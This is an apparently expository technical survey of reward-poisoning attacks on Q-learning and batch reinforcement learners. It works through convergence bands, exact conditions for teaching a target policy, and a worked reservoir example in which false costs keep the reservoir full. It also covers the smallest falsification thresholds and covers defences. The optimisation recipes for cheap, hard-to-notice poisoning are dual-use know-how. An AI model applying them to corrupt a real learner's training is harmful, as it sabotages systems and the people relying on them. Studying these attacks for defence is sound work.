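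Phases of equal, fixed length would have no effect in the long run. The reported rewards would average 1 for A and 0.95 for B, and the table would converge to $Q^*$. Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove a general version of this result, stated for costs instead of rewards. With a step size of $1/(1 + \text{number of visits})$, Q-learning converges, even if the process is not stationary, whenever the running average of the observed costs and the observed frequencies of next states both settle for each state-action pair. Consistency is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary, and a varying attack whose averages settle has the same limit as a consistent attack that reports those averages.

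Their result depends on that choice of step size. Suppose the step size is one over the number of updates raised to the power 3/4, which also meets the classical conditions. After 10,000 updates it is 1/1,000, and a phase of 3,000 updates replaces over 90% of the old difference. After 100 million updates, a phase of 3 million is enough, which is only 3% of the run so far. The attacker can then make the phases such a small share of the run that the plain averages settle while the greedy action keeps flipping.

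### A band that holds for every bounded attack

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that no attack within the per-step bound can move the Q-values permanently beyond a band around $Q^*$. Under the classical conditions on exploration and step sizes, for any tolerance η > 0, however small, with probability 1 there is a time after which every entry satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a)-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}-\eta \;\le\; Q_t(s,a) \;\le\; Q^*(s,a)+\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\eta.$$

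The falsification may depend on the whole history, including the learner's current table, as it does in their fast adaptive attack. The proof traps the attacked run between two others:

1. Record the attacked run: its states, actions, next states and true rewards.
2. Replay the record twice from the same initial table with the same step sizes. One replay adds Δ to every true reward, and the other subtracts Δ.
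3. Compare the upper replay with the attacked run. They start equal. If no entry of the upper table is below the attacked one before an update, none is below it afterwards, because the upper replay receives at least as large a reward, has at least as large a best next entry, and weights the old entry and the target by the same non-negative numbers, 1 − α and α. By induction it stays on top forever. The lower replay stays underneath for the same reason.
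4. Each replay has a consistent falsification, so its table converges. The limits are $Q^*$ + Δ/(1−γ) and $Q^*$ − Δ/(1−γ), and the attacked table lies between the two replays at every step.

The attacked learner in step 1's record chose its actions from a falsified table, unlike in an ordinary training run. Step 4 therefore needs a convergence theorem that holds when the choice of which entry to update next depends on past experience. Tsitsiklis proved one, and pointed out that Watkins and Dayan's original proof had implicitly excluded this case. The choice still must not depend on the next random sample. Zhang and colleagues' attacker meets that condition, since it knows everything except future randomness.

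Zhang and colleagues state the theorem without η, which is a slightly stronger claim than the proof supports, because a convergent sequence can approach its limit from outside the band. In the two-action example, if both entries start at 20 and the attacker always adds 0.1, the entry for A falls toward 11, the top of its band, but never reaches it. The safety thresholds they derive from the band still hold, because they require Δ to be strictly below a limit, which leaves room for a small tolerance.

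The band runs from 9 to 11 for action A and from 8.95 to 10.95 for action B. The swings described above stay within these ranges. Because the ranges overlap almost entirely, the band doesn't determine which action ranks first.

The same proof gives a tighter range when the attacker has less freedom, because the replays use only the highest and lowest rewards the attacker could report for each action. If the attacker can falsify only B's reward, the replays use 1.05 and 0.85 for B and the true reward for A. The entry for A ends up between 10 and 10.45, and the entry for B between 9.85 and 10.5, up to the tolerance. In general, an attacker who changes the falsification over time can keep the table's entries changing, but can't push any entry permanently further than a consistent attack could.

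A small change to the induction removes the waiting time. Replay the record with honest rewards, and suppose that before some update no entry of the attacked table differs from the honest replay by more than Δ/(1−γ). The new entries then differ by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\alpha\Bigl(\Delta+\frac{\gamma\Delta}{1-\gamma}\Bigr)=\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The attacked table therefore stays within Δ/(1−γ) of the honest replay at every step, for any step sizes between 0 and 1. The classical conditions matter only for showing that the honest replay converges to $Q^*$.

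### Disturbances that do no lasting harm

Q-learning still converges to $Q^*$ when the disturbance fades to zero or is zero-mean noise with bounded variance. A lemma in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* covers both cases.

If the falsification fades to zero, the Q-table still converges to $Q^*$. This follows from applying the band theorem to the run from some late moment onward. Every falsification after that moment is below a much smaller bound, so the table ends up in a much narrower band. The moment can be arbitrarily late, so the band shrinks to $Q^*$. The simplest case is an attack that stops altogether. Its effect on the table fades because the later step sizes have an infinite sum.

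A Q-learner can take a long time to recover after an attack ends. Suppose the attacker in the two-action example favours B for the first million updates, with step sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, then stops. B is then 0.15 ahead, and each honest update counts 0.05 in favour of A, so the learner keeps preferring B for another three million updates. An attack can therefore have no effect on the limit and still determine what the learner does for most of the time it is in use.

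Zero-mean noise doesn't change the limit, even if it never fades. For example, an attacker could toss a fair coin at every step to decide whether to add 0.1 to the reward or subtract it. Because the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the accumulated noise converges, so the noise added after a late enough time sums to almost nothing. This requires the noise to have mean zero given the history. The oscillating attack also both raises and lowers rewards, but the sign is known in advance within each long phase, so the errors accumulate.

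The lemma's proof also shows how these cases relate to the band. Let L be the largest error that keeps recurring in the long run, and c the long-run size of whatever part of the falsification doesn't average out. The contraction gives L ≤ γL + c, so L ≤ c/(1−γ). If c is zero, the table converges to $Q^*$. If c is Δ, the bound is Δ/(1−γ), which is the same band as before.

### Learners with a constant step size

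Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, describe a constant step size as common in practice because it helps the learner converge quickly at first. The classical theorems assume a shrinking step size, so they don't apply to such a learner, even without an attack.

If rewards or transitions are random, such a learner's table never settles. Zhang and Xie prove that, for a small enough step size α and a fixed exploration policy that reaches every state-action pair, the table converges only in distribution, meaning that its entries keep changing but their joint probability distribution approaches a fixed one. The table's long-run mean also generally differs from $Q^*$, by an amount roughly proportional to α when the best policy is unique. Averaging the table over time removes the fluctuation but not this bias. Running two learners with step sizes α and 2α, then subtracting the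 second's average from twice the first's, cancels most of the bias.

In *Switching Theory for Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) bounds the expected error by terms that decay exponentially plus a noise floor proportional to √α, where α is the step size. In a simulation in *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (2026), the Q-values were still fluctuating around $Q^*$ after 300,000 iterations, more so with larger step sizes.

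With a constant learning rate α, noise in unpoisoned rewards can keep changing the greedy action indefinitely. Suppose actions A and B have true mean rewards of 1 and 0.95, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the learner updates both Q-values at every step. It ranks B first about 6% of the time with α = 0.1 and about 35% of the time with α = 0.9. A policy change late in training is therefore not enough on its own to infer an attack.

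A constant step size also makes the oscillating attack easier, because the weight of old rewards decays at a constant rate. With α = 0.1 and no noise, alternating phases of ten updates each are enough to keep the greedy action flipping indefinitely. Under shrinking step sizes, the effects of fixed-length phases would average out.

Zhang and colleagues used a constant step size of 0.9 in their experiments, which does not meet the conditions of their theorem. This matters less in their main test environment, a chain of five states, because moves and rewards are deterministic, so an honest learner that kept exploring would converge anyway. The comparison with an honest replay also holds for any constant step size up to 1, so a bounded attack adds at most Δ/(1−γ) to any error caused by noise.

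### Who wants the learner to converge

Huang and Zhu remark that whether an attacker wants convergence depends on the objective. An attacker with a target policy usually wants it, because the learner keeps following that policy once the Q-table settles on values that favor it. In the two-action example, an attacker who wants the learner to choose B can report 0.9 and 1.05 forever.

The attacker only needs the target actions to end up permanently ranked first, even if the values in the learner's table keep changing. Zhang and colleagues measure an attack by the number of steps at which the table disagrees with the target policy, and call it feasible if the expected total is finite. The flipping attack is not feasible by this definition, because the learner stops ranking B first in every other phase.

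An attacker may want the Q-table never to settle, for example to hold up an operator who is waiting for training to finish or to make a controller's behaviour unpredictable. If the falsification at each step is bounded, the attacker can at most keep the values moving within the band forever, because making them diverge would require unbounded false rewards. If the aim is to reduce the learner's true reward, oscillation can be the weaker attack. Choosing B lowers that reward by 0.05 per step, so a consistent attack that teaches B permanently does more damage than one that lets the learner return to A in every other phase.

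## Choosing false rewards that teach a target policy

If an attacker reports a fixed table of false rewards, Q-learning converges to the Q-values for those rewards. To teach a target policy, the attacker therefore needs false rewards whose Q-values rank the policy's action first in every state. In 2019 Huang and Zhu proved exactly which false rewards do this.

### The exact condition

Write π† for the target policy. The attacker first works out what this policy would be worth if the false rewards were genuine. Its value V†(s) from each state solves

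$$V^\dagger(s) = \tilde r(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi^\dagger(s))\,V^\dagger(s').$$

There is one linear equation per state, and only the false rewards for the target actions appear in them. Q-learning then converges to a table that ranks the target actions first if and only if, for every state s and every other action a,

$$\tilde r(s,a) < V^\dagger(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^\dagger(s').$$

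The right-hand side is the reward at which taking action a once and then returning to the target policy is worth the same as following the target policy throughout. With S states and A actions, there are S(A−1) of these inequalities.

If the inequalities hold, Q-learning learns the target policy. In a table where each entry is its false reward plus the discounted V† of the next state, the inequalities make the target action's entry the highest in each state, so the table satisfies the Bellman equation for the false rewards. Only one table satisfies this equation, and Q-learning converges to it. Conversely, if the target action has the highest entry in each state of the limiting table, that entry equals V†. Every other entry in that state is lower, which gives the inequalities.

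If the target policy in the earlier drone problem is to fly back and forth across the destination, V† is 5.263 in the far state and 4.737 in the near one. The break-even reward for holding near is 4.737 − 0.9 × 4.737 = 0.474, the same value at which the drone's policy changed.

The condition also shows how to choose the false rewards. The attacker picks any rewards for the target actions, computes V†, and reports a reward below break-even for every other action. An attacker who can falsify every reward can therefore teach any policy.

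### Flooding a reservoir

Huang and Zhu test this on a model of a hydroelectric reservoir. The water level is full, medium or low, and at each step the learner opens or shuts the valve that feeds the turbine. The learner minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, so the inequality reverses and every non-target action must cost more than its break-even amount. Generating electricity earns money, so it has a negative cost. Shutting the valve on a full reservoir costs 30, because unexpected rain could make it overflow. The discount factor is 0.8.

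| Level | Valve | Chance of full next | Chance of medium next | Chance of low next | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Shut | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Full | Open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | −5 |
| Medium | Shut | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 6 |
| Medium | Open | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −10 |
| Low | Shut | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Low | Open | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the true costs, the best (lowest) entries of the limiting table are −26.61 at the full level, −27.19 at medium and −19.12 at low. Shutting the valve when the reservoir is full costs 30 and leaves it full, so the entry for that action is 30 + 0.8 × (−26.61) = 8.71, which is worse than the −26.61 for opening. The learner therefore opens the valve at the full and medium levels and shuts it at the low level so that the reservoir can refill.

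Suppose the attacker wants the valve shut when the reservoir is full and open otherwise. Huang and Zhu start with false costs of 3, 2 and 1 for the target actions at the full, medium and low levels. The values of the target policy follow:

- A full reservoir with the valve shut stays full, so its value is 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15.
- A low reservoir with the valve open stays low, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.
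- The medium level satisfies V = 2 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 15 + 0.2V + 0.7 × 5), which gives 7.14.

The break-even costs of the other three actions are then:

- Opening when full: 15 − 0.8 × (0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 7.14) = 7.40.
- Shutting at medium: 7.14 − 0.8 × (0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 7.14) = −2.34.
- Shutting when low: 5 − 0.8 × (0.1 × 15 + 0.5 × 7.14 + 0.4 × 5) = −0.66.

Adding a margin of 1 to each completes the false table.

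| Level | Valve | True cost | False cost | Honest Q-value | Q-value under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Shut (target) | 30 | 3 | 8.71 | 15 |
| Full | Open | −5 | 8.40 | −26.61 | 16 |
| Medium | Shut | 6 | −1.34 | −15.47 | 8.14 |
| Medium | Open (target) | −10 | 2 | −27.19 | 7.14 |
| Low | Shut | 0 | 0.34 | −19.12 | 6 |
| Low | Open (target) | 0 | 1 | −15.30 | 5 |

Huang and Zhu report a false cost of 10.86 and a Q-value of 18.46 for opening when full. This cost also meets the condition, since it is above 7.40, but a margin of 1 gives a cost of 8.40.

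At the medium and low levels, the attacker reports a lower cost for the action it wants the learner to avoid. At medium, shutting the valve has a false cost of −1.34, while opening it has a false cost of 2. The learner still opens the valve because shutting it would probably fill the reservoir, and the attacker assigns high false costs to a full reservoir. Someone who inspected the false costs one level at a time could easily guess the wrong target policy.

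Once the reservoir is full, the learned policy keeps it full. The true discounted cost from that state is 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150, whereas the policy learned without poisoning would have earned 26.61. A reservoir that starts at the medium level has a one-in-eight chance of getting stuck at full. Otherwise it runs down to low and stays there, generating nothing of value.

### The cheapest false table

Many false tables pass the test, and an attacker who wants to avoid notice will prefer one close to the true table. Huang and Zhu therefore minimise the distance between the false table and the true one, subject to the inequalities. V† is linear in the false rewards, so the inequalities are linear too. The tables that pass therefore form a convex set, so any weighted average of two successful tables is also successful. If the distance is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared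 changes, the problem is convex, so any local minimum is a global one and standard software can find it.

Because the inequalities are strict, the attacker can approach the minimum but not reach it. In the reservoir the limit is a distance of about 30.8, with these false costs:

| Level | Shut | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.69 | 3.77 |
| Medium | 6 (honest) | −1.19 |
| Low | 6.22 | 3.51 |

Here the two actions tie at the full and low levels, so the attacker has to move slightly further to break the ties. The table built above from costs of 3, 2 and 1 is at a distance of 33.3, which is not much worse.

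If the attacker instead minimizes the number of entries it alters, however large each alteration, the objective is not convex, because the average of two attacks that each alter one entry may alter two. Huang and Zhu classify the result as a combinatorial problem, in which the attacker has to choose which entries to alter. For a given choice of entries, it is easy to check whether any false values work, but the number of choices doubles with each additional entry. The reservoir has 64 subsets of entries to check, while an environment with 100 states and two actions has about 10⁶⁰.

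In the reservoir example, an attacker can teach the target policy by falsifying only the cost of opening the valve when the reservoir is full. With all other costs left true, the target policy's values are 150, 2.38 and 0, so the break-even cost of that action is 150 − 0.8 × (0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 2.38) = 112.67. Reporting 113 instead of −5 is therefore enough, since the other two inequalities already hold with the true costs. This attack changes one entry by 118, whereas the largest change to any entry in the attack with the smallest Frobenius norm is about 27.

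### Attacks through a subset of states

This one-entry attack also changes the learner's action at the low level from shut to open, even though the attacker alters none of the costs there. Shutting the valve at the low level lets the reservoir refill, and it may then become full. When a full reservoir has a high cost, it is better to stay low at a cost of 0.

As the reported cost of opening the valve when full rises from −5, the learner's policy changes first at the low level. The policy stays the same until the cost reaches about 35.2. Between 35.2 and 112.7, the learner opens the valve at every level, which differs from the honest policy only at the low level, where the attacker falsified nothing. The learner shuts the valve when full only once the cost exceeds 112.7. Huang and Zhu conclude that, in general, an attacker doesn't need to falsify anything in a state to change the policy there.

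Their third theorem gives a condition under which an attacker who can falsify costs in only some states can teach a target policy whatever the true costs are. In the other states, the inequalities require the true cost of each non-target action to exceed a break-even cost. This break-even cost is a weighted sum of the costs of the target actions in all states, some of which the attacker controls. If some combination of changes to the costs it controls lowers all these break-even costs at once, the attacker can scale up those changes until every inequality in the states it cannot touch holds. In the states it does control, it reports a high enough cost for every non-target action.

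The weights depend on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the target policy, but not on the costs. If the attacker controls the full and medium levels, the one inequality left to satisfy is the one for shutting the valve when low:

$$c(\text{low, shut}) > -0.59\,\tilde c(\text{full, shut}) - 0.48\,\tilde c(\text{medium, open}) + 2.07\,c(\text{low, open})$$

Both weights on the attacker's costs are negative, so raising either cost far enough satisfies the inequality. If the attacker controls only the full level, it must satisfy two inequalities, one for shutting at medium and one for shutting at low. Its cost for shutting at full has a weight of −2.08 in the first and −0.59 in the second. A high enough cost satisfies both, so controlling the full level is always enough.

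An attacker who controls only the low level can't teach the target policy. The weight at that level is −1.87 in the inequality for opening when full, but +2.27 in the one for shutting at medium. The learner will shut the valve when full only if a low reservoir looks terrible, but it will open the valve at medium, which usually leads to low, only if a low reservoir looks tolerable. With the true costs at the other two levels, the false cost of opening when low would have to be both above 63.0 and below 33.7, which is impossible.

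In general, failing the test means only that the attack fails for *some* true costs, and it may still succeed for the environment's actual costs. Huang and Zhu show how an attacker who knows the transition probabilities can run the test with optimisation software, using Gordan's theorem on systems of linear inequalities.

### Poisoning a stored dataset

Some learners do not act in the environment while they learn, but work from a fixed log of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An attacker with access to such a log can see all the data before changing anything. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who may change any reward in the log but does not change the states or actions.

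Their main victim estimates the environment from the log and then plans in it. It uses the observed frequencies of next states as the transition probabilities $\hat P$ and the average recorded reward for each state-action pair as $\hat R$. A Q-learner that kept drawing records at random from the log, with suitable step sizes, would converge to the same Q-table, because the draws are samples from that estimated environment.

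Let r⁰ be the original list of rewards, r the poisoned one and m > 0 a margin. The attacker solves

$$\min_{r,\,Q}\ \|r-r^0\|_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) - Q(s,a) \ge m$$

for every state s and every other action a. A second constraint ties Q to the poisoned log: each entry must equal the average poisoned reward for that state and action, plus the discounted value, under $\hat P$, of following the target policy from the next state onward.

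The exponent p determines how the attacker measures the total change to the rewards. The attacker minimizes the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1, the square root of the sum of their squares when p = 2, and the largest absolute change when p = ∞. All three give a convex problem with linear constraints. The margin replaces strict inequalities with non-strict ones, so an attack with the smallest total change exists.

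The constraints serve the same purpose as Huang and Zhu's inequalities, but Q is now a variable that the solver finds along with the rewards. Ma and colleagues also prove that, under any of these three measures, at least one optimal attack shifts all rewards for the same state-action pair by the same amount.

The problem has a solution whenever every state-action pair appears in the log. The proof uses a Q-table with m for each target action and 0 for every other action. By the Bellman equation, the rewards that produce this table are (1−γ)m for target actions and −γm for all others. These rewards don't depend on the transition probabilities, because every state has the same best value, so an attacker could use them without a model of the environment.

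For the reservoir with a margin of 1, the recipe gives a cost of −0.2 for each target action and 0.8 for each other action. The Frobenius distance between this crude table and the true costs is 32.7, only 6% more than the minimum that an attacker with full knowledge can approach. This example favors the recipe because most of the distance comes from the true cost of 30, and even the smallest successful attack has to cancel most of that cost.

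Ma and colleagues also bound how much an attacker must change the rewards. Let D be the largest amount by which a target action trails the best other action in the unpoisoned Q-table, plus the margin. The attacker must change at least one reward by (1−γ)D/2 or more, but never needs to change any reward by more than (1+γ)D/2. The upper bound holds because raising the Q-values of all target actions by D/2 and lowering the others by D/2 establishes the target policy, and producing this new table changes no reward by more than (1+γ)D/2. The lower bound holds because some Q-value must move by at least D/2, and changing rewards by at most Δ moves no Q-value by more than Δ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 the upper bound is 19 times the lower, so an attacker can estimate the required change only roughly from the unpoisoned data.

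One of their experiments uses a grid in which an agent walks from a start to a goal. The reward is −1 for entering a white square, −10 for entering a grey square and 2 for reaching the goal. The policy learned from the original rewards takes a longer route to avoid the grey squares, and the target policy takes a shortcut through two of them. The log has one record for each state-action pair. With p = 2 and a margin of 0.1, the attack succeeds with a reward change of size 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards.

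With p = 1, the solver changes only one reward, adding 3.27 to the action "go up" at the goal. The agent stays at the goal forever once it arrives, so it can collect this reward at every step. This makes arriving sooner worth two rewards of −10. The attack requires the log to include actions taken after the agent has reached the goal. If each run ended on arrival, the attacker would have to change rewards somewhere else.

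The sum of absolute changes is a useful substitute for the number of altered entries because it keeps the problem convex and its solutions tend to leave most rewards unchanged. Ma and colleagues saw this again with a simulated vehicle under a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They moved the point where the vehicle came to rest by changing 10 of 400 recorded rewards. The total change was 5.44, compared with a total of 2,088.57 for the original rewards. The attacker can target only policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost, because such a controller can learn no others. Ma and colleagues therefore derived the target policy from a quadratic cost chosen by the attacker.

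Later work on poisoned logs includes attacks on other properties of the data. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns coverage, which is how well the recorded sequences match the policies a learner might adopt.

### Changing the rewards or the environment

An attacker may be able to change which states actions lead to, as well as the rewards for those actions. A supplier, for example, can affect a shop's stock levels more easily than its accounts. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) compares the two kinds of attack on learners that maximise their undiscounted average reward per step. In the paper's setting, the attacker knows the environment but not the learner's algorithm.

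The attack must make the target policy beat every other policy by at least a margin m in average reward. With S states and A actions, there are A^S − 1 other policies, which is over a million for 20 states and two actions. But only the target's neighbours need checking, the S(A−1) policies that differ from it in exactly one state. If the target beats all of these by m, any other policy can be changed to match it one state at a time, without lowering that policy's average reward, until it becomes a neighbour. The target therefore beats every other policy by at least m too.

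For attacks on rewards, the constraints are again linear and the problem always has a solution. If the attacker also decides to leave the rewards of the target actions alone, the best attack has a formula. It lowers the reward of each other action by

$$\frac{\bigl[\rho(\text{neighbour})-\rho(\text{target})+m\bigr]^+}{\mu(s)}$$

where ρ is a policy's honest average reward, the neighbour is the policy that takes this action in state s, and μ(s) is the share of its time that the neighbour spends there. The superscript plus replaces a negative number with zero. If the neighbour rarely visits s, the change has to be large, because it affects the neighbour's average only on those visits.

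Attacks on transitions are harder than attacks on rewards. The obvious method is to make unwanted actions lead more often to the state that is worst for the target policy. This fails if every state and action gives the same reward, because all policies then have the same average reward. The general problem is also not convex, because the share of time a policy spends in each state depends on the transitions, which the attacker changes. It becomes convex if the attacker does not change the transitions of the target actions.

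Rakhsha and colleagues tested reward and transition attacks on a chain of four states. The agent moves left or right, each move works 90% of the time and otherwise lands in a random state, and the target policy is always to go right. Reward attacks succeeded at every margin tested, up to 1, while transition attacks became impossible at margins above 0.85. On a chain of 100 states, the general reward attack took 0.83 seconds to compute, and the general transition attack took 157 seconds with an approximate method.

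*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the same work, added discounted rewards and attacks that change rewards and transitions together. In its simulations, the combined attack could require much less total weighted change than attacking either alone. This comparison depends on the weights, which counted a unit of change in reward three times as heavily as a unit of change in transition probability.

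They also tested an attack on a running Q-learner, where the false reward table closest to the true one may not require the least falsification over time. A learner that has adopted the target policy takes the target actions at almost every step. If the rewards for those actions are false, the attacker must keep falsifying them for as long as the learner runs. If only the other actions have false rewards, the attacker falsifies a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy.

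In the reservoir example, the attack with the smallest Frobenius norm can require a larger average change per step than an attack that alters only one entry. The minimum-norm attack lowers the cost of shutting the valve on a full reservoir by about 27, and the attacker has to make this change at nearly every step once the reservoir is full. The one-entry attack makes a change of 118, but only when the learner opens the valve. If the learner picks a random action 10% of the time, it opens the valve on 5% of the steps spent at the full level. The average change per step at that level is then about 5.9 for the one-entry attack and about 26 for the minimum-norm attack.

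Rakhsha and colleagues assume that every policy keeps visiting every state, so their theorems don't cover the reservoir. Under that assumption, they prove that if an attack leaves the feedback for target actions unchanged, its average change per step is at most its largest change multiplied by the fraction of steps on which the learner departs from the target policy. In simulations with γ = 0.99, their Q-learner adopted the target policy with a small average change. The average fell at first, then levelled off because the learner kept exploring other actions and the attacker had to falsify the feedback each time.

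## How much falsification an attack needs

An attacker who can report any reward for any action can teach any policy. Most attackers are limited either in how far they can change a single reward or in how much they can change rewards in total over a run. The best attack depends on which limit applies, because an attack that changes each reward only slightly can still require a very large total change.

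### Attacks too small to succeed

If a target action's Q-value is g below that of the best action in the same state, the attacker must change some entry of the Q-table that learning converges to by more than g/2 to make the target action the best. Changing each reward by at most Δ changes each entry by at most Δ/(1−γ), so the attack fails whenever Δ is below (1−γ)g/2.

If a target policy differs from the honest one in several states, the attacker has to reverse the ranking in all of them, so the state with the largest g sets the limit. Huang and Zhu call the set of false reward tables within this distance of the true one the "robust region" for that target policy. A defender who knows $Q^*$ and can guess the target can compute the region's size. An attacker can do the same to check whether an attempt is hopeless, and might then pick a target with a smaller region.

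Huang and Zhu proved this for consistent falsification. Zhang and colleagues extended it to attacks that change over time, using their band around $Q^*$, and added two more thresholds. Write G for the largest amount by which a target action trails the best action in any state, and g for the smallest action gap between the best and second-best actions in any state. Then

$$\Delta_1=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2},\qquad \Delta_2=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,G}{2},\qquad \Delta_3=\frac{(1+\gamma)\,G}{2}.$$

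- Below Δ₁, the learner eventually follows the true optimal policy whatever the attacker does, because the band for the best action in each state lies entirely above the bands for the others.
- Below Δ₂, the learner may end up with a wrong policy, but it cannot settle on the target policy. This threshold is the radius of Huang and Zhu's robust region.
- Above Δ₃, a consistent attack succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues prove the last claim with the construction that Ma and colleagues used on stored logs. It raises the Q-values of the target actions and lowers those of the other actions by the same amount. The attack leaves Q-values unchanged in states where the attacker has no preference.

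Their example is a chain of five states in which the learner moves left or right. Each move earns −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end adds 1. The discount factor is 0.9. The attacker wants the learner to go left in the leftmost state, where it hits a wall and stays in the same state. Without poisoning, the values of going right are 0.9, 0.71, 0.539 and 0.385, working back from the goal. Hitting the wall once and then going right is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.385 = 0.247, so the gap between the two actions in the leftmost state is about 0.139. This is the smallest gap in the chain and the only one the attacker has to reverse, so Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0.0069. Δ₃ is 0.132.

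Zhang and colleagues ran the consistent attack 1,000 times with Δ = 0.2. Over 100,000 steps, the learner's table disagreed with the target policy on an average of 9,430 steps, so the attack worked, as the theorem requires. Their attacks at Δ = 0.1 also worked, even though 0.1 is below Δ₃, so they concluded that the thresholds are not tight.

Δ₃ is (1+γ)/(1−γ) times Δ₂ in any environment, the same ratio as between Ma and colleagues' two bounds. This ratio rises from 19 when γ is 0.9 to 199 when γ is 0.99. For a far-sighted learner, the theorems therefore leave almost the whole range of attacks of interest unresolved.

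### Where the true minimum lies

In the reservoir model, which uses costs, suppose the attacker wants the valve shut at the full level, open at medium and shut at low. This differs from the honest policy only at the full level, where shutting the valve has a Q-value of 8.71 and opening it has −26.61. The gap is 35.32 and the discount factor is 0.8, so attacks smaller than 3.53 fail and attacks larger than 31.79 can succeed. Huang and Zhu report the 3.53 figure and note that an attacker who can change one entry by at most 3.5 cannot succeed.

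Neither paper gives the smallest Δ that works for the reservoir, so the calculation here is an addition to their results. Huang and Zhu's inequalities for the target policy are linear in the false costs, and so is the requirement that each false cost lie within Δ of the true one. Minimising Δ is therefore a linear programme. Its solution is about 17.66, five times the lower threshold and a little over half the upper one. A table with slightly larger changes is easy to check by hand:

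| Level | Valve | True cost | False cost | Q-value under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Shut (target) | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| Full | Open | −5 | 13 | 62.03 |
| Medium | Shut | 6 | 24 | 72.59 |
| Medium | Open (target) | −10 | 8 | 61.84 |
| Low | Shut (target) | 0 | 18 | 69.91 |
| Low | Open | 0 | 18 | 73.93 |

Every cost changes by exactly 18, and the target action has the lower Q-value at each level.

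The attack is equivalent to changing a single cost. It raises five of the six costs by 18, and adding the same constant to every cost never changes the best policy. Subtracting 18 from every falsified cost therefore leaves only one change, which lowers the cost of shutting the valve on a full reservoir from 30 to −6. Until shutting becomes the best action there, lowering its cost reduces only its own Q-value, so the cost has to fall by 35.32 for that Q-value to equal the best action's. Spreading that change over the whole table halves the largest change to any one entry, to 17.66.

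The same method works for any target policy in a task that never ends. The attacker raises the reward of each target action by the amount its value trails that of the best action, then adds a little more to break the tie. Subtracting a constant from every reward then halves the largest change. A consistent attack can therefore succeed with any Δ above G/2, which improves on Δ₃ by a factor of 1+γ. This result doesn't carry over directly to tasks like the chain, because shifting every reward by a constant there also makes longer episodes more or less attractive.

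An attacker sometimes needs even less than G/2. In the drone problem, the gap is 1, so a Δ just above 0.5 is enough to make the drone fly back and forth across its destination. But an attacker who can change all the rewards needs just over 0.263. The attacker lowers the reward for holding near by that amount, from 1 to about 0.737, and raises both rewards along the back-and-forth route by the same amount. This smaller change is enough because the drone collects a raised reward at every step, and the increases accumulate.

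| Task | Every attack fails below | Smallest consistent attack | Zhang and colleagues guarantee success above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, γ = 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.95 |
| Drone, γ = 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.251 | 0.995 |
| Reservoir, γ = 0.8 | 3.53 | 17.66 | 31.79 |

Making the drone more far-sighted cuts the certified threshold to a tenth but hardly changes how much falsification an attacker needs. The lower threshold is exact only where the attacker can use the full multiplier of 1/(1−γ) in both directions. If two actions lead to two separate places that the learner never leaves, the attacker can add Δ to every reward that follows one action and subtract Δ from every reward that follows the other, and an attack just above Δ₂ succeeds. In the drone problem, both actions lead back to the same two states, so much of the falsification raises or lowers the two Q-values together.

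The middle column covers only consistent attacks. An attack that varies over time might succeed with less falsification, and the theorems rule this out only below Δ₂.

A falsification larger than Δ₁ may also fail to change the learned policy. Huang and Zhu give an example with a version of the reservoir in which shutting the valve at the full level costs 9 instead of 30. The smallest gap is 3.82, at the low level, so Δ₁ is 0.38. They changed the six costs by up to 2. Every Q-value rose by between 3.74 and 5.68, but the learned policy stayed the same because the entries in each row rose by similar amounts.

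### Larger action gaps as a defence

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best actions lead the others by a wide margin, because Δ₁ is proportional to the smallest gap. This advice is sound, but not every way of widening a gap helps.

Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies every gap between a state's Q-values by 10, but this protects the learner only if the attacker's limit stays the same. If the attacker corrupts the sensor from which the learner computes its reward, that limit also grows tenfold. Potential-based shaping doesn't help either, because it shifts all of a state's Q-values equally and leaves the gaps unchanged.

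A designer can do better by penalising actions that the best policy avoids. If opening the valve at the low level cost 10 instead of 0, its Q-value would rise by 10 and nothing else in the honest table would change. The smallest gap would then be 11.71, at the medium level, and Δ₁ would rise from 0.38 to 1.17. But the designer must already know which actions are wrong. If two actions are almost equally good, an artificial gap might also enforce the worse one.

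### What a whole run costs

An attacker who wants to minimize the total falsification does better to leave the costs of the target actions unchanged, as in the earlier one-entry attack on the reservoir. By contrast, the table of false costs above requires a change of 18 at every step, forever.

If the attacker reports the true costs of the target actions, the target policy's values are 150 at full, 23.3 at medium and 31.3 at low. The attacker then has to report a cost for opening the valve of more than 100.97 at full and more than 6.27 at low, so 101 and 7 are enough. The largest change is 106, about six times the minimum found above, but the attacker makes it only when the learner departs from the target policy.

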